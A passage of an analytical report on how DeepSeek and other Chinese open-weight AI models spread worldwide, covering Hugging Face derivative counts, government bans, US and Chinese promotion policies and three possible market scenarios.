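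Hugging Face also counts derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model. Sunbird's Sunflower, for example, is a derivative of Qwen. In August, Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, as quoted by Constellation Research. Developers had been adding around 200 Qwen derivatives a day all year, so the total did not depend on a few popular launches.

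But an earlier count from Hugging Face breaks the totals down by type, and Qwen's lead looks narrower there.

| Type of derivative, earlier in 2026 | Qwen | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 94,320 | 38,865 |
| Fine-tuned models | 28,908 | 32,433 |
| Quantised copies | 9,564 | 3,187 |
| All derivatives, including other types | 134,553 | 74,703 |

An adapter is a small file that adjusts a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Developers can often make one cheaply in an afternoon, and many are experiments that nobody else will use. Qwen's lead came mostly from adapters, while Google was slightly ahead in fine-tuned models, which usually take more work. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, ranked above Meta in the same list almost entirely because of adapters. The figures show that many people experiment with Qwen, but are a poor measure of how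 many businesses depend on it.

DeepSeek was not among the top eight organisations in that list. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described adoption at the start of 2026 as mostly Qwen "with a little help from DeepSeek". Yet on OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers, DeepSeek's models processed more text in the year to November 2025 than any other open-weight developer's. These findings are compatible because people download and modify small models, of which Alibaba publishes many, but usually pay a hosting company to run a model as large as DeepSeek's.

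### Rivals that the bans do not name

DeepSeek no longer has the best Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model took first place in a ranking of models for building websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By early December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

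The DHS order names DeepSeek and its affiliates, and the public part of Australia's Deny List contains no other Chinese AI company. A US Treasury supplier that had to remove DeepSeek's weights from its software could replace them with Kimi's and still comply with the order. The Treasury would then face much the same risks from a different Chinese company.

Georgia's and Kansas's bills avoided this by covering other Chinese models too. But a broader rule also bars agencies from using many of the best models they can run on their own computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

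Instead of banning a company by name, an agency could test each model for the weaknesses it is worried about and refuse any service that sends text to a country on a published list. This would take more work, but the rules would not go out of date whenever a new Chinese model overtook the old one.

### What the bans cost DeepSeek

Nobody seems to have published figures that isolate how a ban affects DeepSeek's use. South Korea is the most promising case, because the app was missing from app stores there for ten weeks in early 2025. But simply comparing downloads before and after would mislead, because interest in DeepSeek was fading everywhere that spring. In China, where it faced no ban, downloads fell by 72%.

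If Australian downloads of DeepSeek had fallen by 75% between the first and second quarters of 2025, the government's ban and other factors specific to Australia would account for very little of the fall, judging by the Chinese figure. The ban would look devastating only if the Australian figure were considered alone.

The bans also cover too few people to have much direct effect on the app's audience. The civilian agencies that DHS covers employ fewer than two million people, less than 1% of working-age Americans. Even if all of them had used DeepSeek at work and then stopped, Microsoft's figure for the country would hardly have changed.

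EMARKETER attributes DeepSeek's low use in North America and much of Europe partly to security concerns and restrictions. Bad publicity may well have put people off, even where the app is legal. But use also remained low in South Korea after the regulator allowed the app back. Habit would keep DeepSeek's share low even without a ban, since a German who has used ChatGPT since 2023, for example, has a history of conversations in it and little reason to switch.

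Price explains little of this, since the app is free everywhere. Quality better explains changes over time. DeepSeek grew fastest when R1 outperformed the free version of ChatGPT, and it lost ground when R2 did not appear.

### Contracts, companies and investors

DeepSeek had little revenue to lose from American public contracts. If an agency wanted summaries of 40,000 public comments, with 1,000 tokens per comment and 200 per summary, DeepSeek would earn about $11 at V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices. The company that sells the agency the finished program might charge thousands of times as much, so it would lose far more than DeepSeek if the agency canceled.

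Private American companies have evidently not given up Chinese models. Just Security describes Chinese open models as widely used by US companies, even as officials discussed ways to discourage their use, including a declaration of national emergency, disclosure requirements and warning letters from financial regulators.

Such talk can affect purchases without becoming law. A bank that expects to use a model for five years may choose a slightly worse American one to avoid replacing a Chinese one later. It would probably not announce this, so the effect would be hard to detect. Microsoft's silence about its DeepSeek-based Cowork model could be an example, or it could mean that a better model came along.

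The restrictions do not seem to have deterred investors. DeepSeek's valuation rose by about 54% between its June 2026 funding round and its autumn round, which came after DHS signed its order. The autumn investors may, however, have committed their money before the order became public. The named investors are Chinese companies, so their investment shows that DeepSeek can raise plenty of money at home, but not what American or European funds would have paid if politics had not kept them away. Beijing may also restrict foreign funds. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits on who can fund the country's AI start-ups, according to Fortune (2026).

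### The American response

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It calls for exporting the "full American AI technology stack" to partners abroad, meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and the software built on them. The same day, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies can propose packages of these products, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

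A package of this kind competes with Huawei more than with DeepSeek. It might well appeal to a ministry in Nairobi that needs a data centre, but it would offer nothing to a developer who needs a free model that fits on a laptop.

The plan also encourages American companies to publish open models, which would help that developer more. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss two weeks later. By August 2026 Meta and Nvidia had also released new open models, which Rai describes as a response to Chinese competition. Nvidia has a reason to give models away, because it sells chips to whoever runs them.

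American companies have tried to attract users with free subscriptions, especially in India, which has hundreds of millions of internet users and no ban on private use of DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there, a plan between the free version and the standard subscription, for 399 rupees a month (about $4.50). That November it began giving new Indian subscribers a free year. Google offered its paid Gemini plan free for 18 months to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator, and Perplexity made a similar deal with Jio's competitor Airtel. Google also offered a free year to university students in several African countries.

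DeepSeek's app is already free, so no company can undercut it, but OpenAI and Google can give away better products. The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go in India expired in November 2026, so OpenAI is only now finding out how many Indians will pay. The Qwen app's results suggest that most people who join for a giveaway leave when it ends, but that the company may still benefit substantially.

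Google also has the advantage of Android, which costs users nothing and runs on most phones in Africa, including Transsion's. More than 100 million people use Gemini on Apple devices, which leaves most of its billion users on Android, according to 赵 in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*. If a preinstalled assistant is enough to win users, Google stands to gain more in Africa from Android than DeepSeek does from Huawei.

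The US government has sometimes worked against its own export policy. In June 2026 it ordered restrictions on foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended them for all users, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban was brief, but a foreign government that had built a service on one of these models would have learned that Washington could cut off its access, which nobody can do when the model weights are already on that government's own servers.

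### China's promotion of open models

China's government also promotes its AI abroad. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that China wanted to share its AI experience and products with developing countries, and the government published a plan supporting open-source cooperation. CCPIT, an official trade-promotion body, advertised Qwen's download record.

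Companies have done most of the practical work of spreading Chinese models. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, updates them often and sells the cloud computing to run them in Southeast Asia and Africa. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes this as a strategy to make Qwen a component that developers reuse across products. Huawei makes a similar offer to African start-ups, which get the model for free and pay for the servers.

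R1 gave other Chinese companies a reason to publish their own models' weights. According to Stanford HAI, R1 and V3 appealed to users because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not always the best. A company without ChatGPT's reputation could therefore find customers abroad this way.

Beijing may be reconsidering foreign access to China's most capable models, including open ones. Quartz (2026) reported that commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 to discuss limiting it. The talks had no timetable and might not lead to restrictions. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash in September and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so no general ban on releasing strong models seems to have taken effect.

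Commercial pressure could have the same result, because a company that releases its best models for free needs another way to fund the next one. Alibaba has already kept its newest Qwen models closed, and TNW reports that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open ones.

### Two blocs

The world may be dividing into an American market and a Chinese one. The strongest evidence is that the five countries without normal access to American services in 2025 had the highest DeepSeek shares outside China. Governments on both sides are also adding barriers. The US government removed DeepSeek from its systems and briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, while the Chinese government considered keeping China's best models within the country.

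If this reading is right, governments that banned DeepSeek would likely ban Alibaba and Moonshot next, and eventually extend the restrictions to private companies. Chinese companies would likely publish fewer of their best models. A start-up in Nairobi would likely find it harder to combine an American cloud service with a Chinese model, because each side would attach conditions to its products.

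Users have not followed their governments very closely so far. Many Russians go to some trouble to use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese are the languages whose share of ChatGPT's users has grown fastest since July 2023. All three started from very small shares, but most of their speakers live in countries that border China or Russia or have close ties to them. ChatGPT's growth among these speakers would be surprising if countries were strictly divided into blocs.

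### A mixed market

Alternatively, most countries may go on using both Chinese and Western models. Sunbird moved between Qwen and Gemma as its needs changed, and Curacel gives routine work to a Chinese model and sensitive work to Western ones. Two American companies, Airbnb and Cursor, built on Chinese model weights. Munga warns against reading such decisions as "choosing China", since developers use whichever product suits them.

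If this reading is right, market shares in countries friendly to either side will shift within months of a good release, as Kimi's did in July 2026. A ban on one company would also mostly help its closest substitutes. A developer who lost DeepSeek would switch to Qwen or Kimi if the rules allowed it, and to an American model only if they didn't.

There is good evidence of a mixed market among developers, who can replace a model without their customers noticing, but less evidence of one among the public. Most people do not compare assistants, and a shop worker in Harare who finds Gemini already on her phone may never install another. Zimbabwe could therefore have a mixed market for model weights even if almost all the assistant apps people use there are American.

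### A passing lead

The third reading is that DeepSeek benefited from a temporary gap in price and quality, which its competitors will close. Its loss of users in China is strong evidence that people leave the app when they find something they prefer. In CAISI's tests, a small American model was already cheaper than V4-Pro on some tasks, and the free plans in India could eliminate DeepSeek's remaining appeal there.

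If American price cuts are drawing users away from DeepSeek, its share should fall first in countries where OpenAI and Google make generous offers and hold up in Cuba, which they do not serve. Testing this would require new market-share data from Microsoft. DeepSeek's decline in China does not show that American price cuts work, because the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba overtook it there.

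American open-weight models had not begun to catch up with Qwen by August 2026, although the prediction is that they should. Between Hugging Face's two counts that year, the number of Qwen derivatives grew by 12.6% and Google derivatives by 10.4%, so Qwen's lead was still widening. Price cuts are also unlikely to end that lead, since Google's open models are already free. An American company would have to offer developers a better model or a wider choice of sizes.
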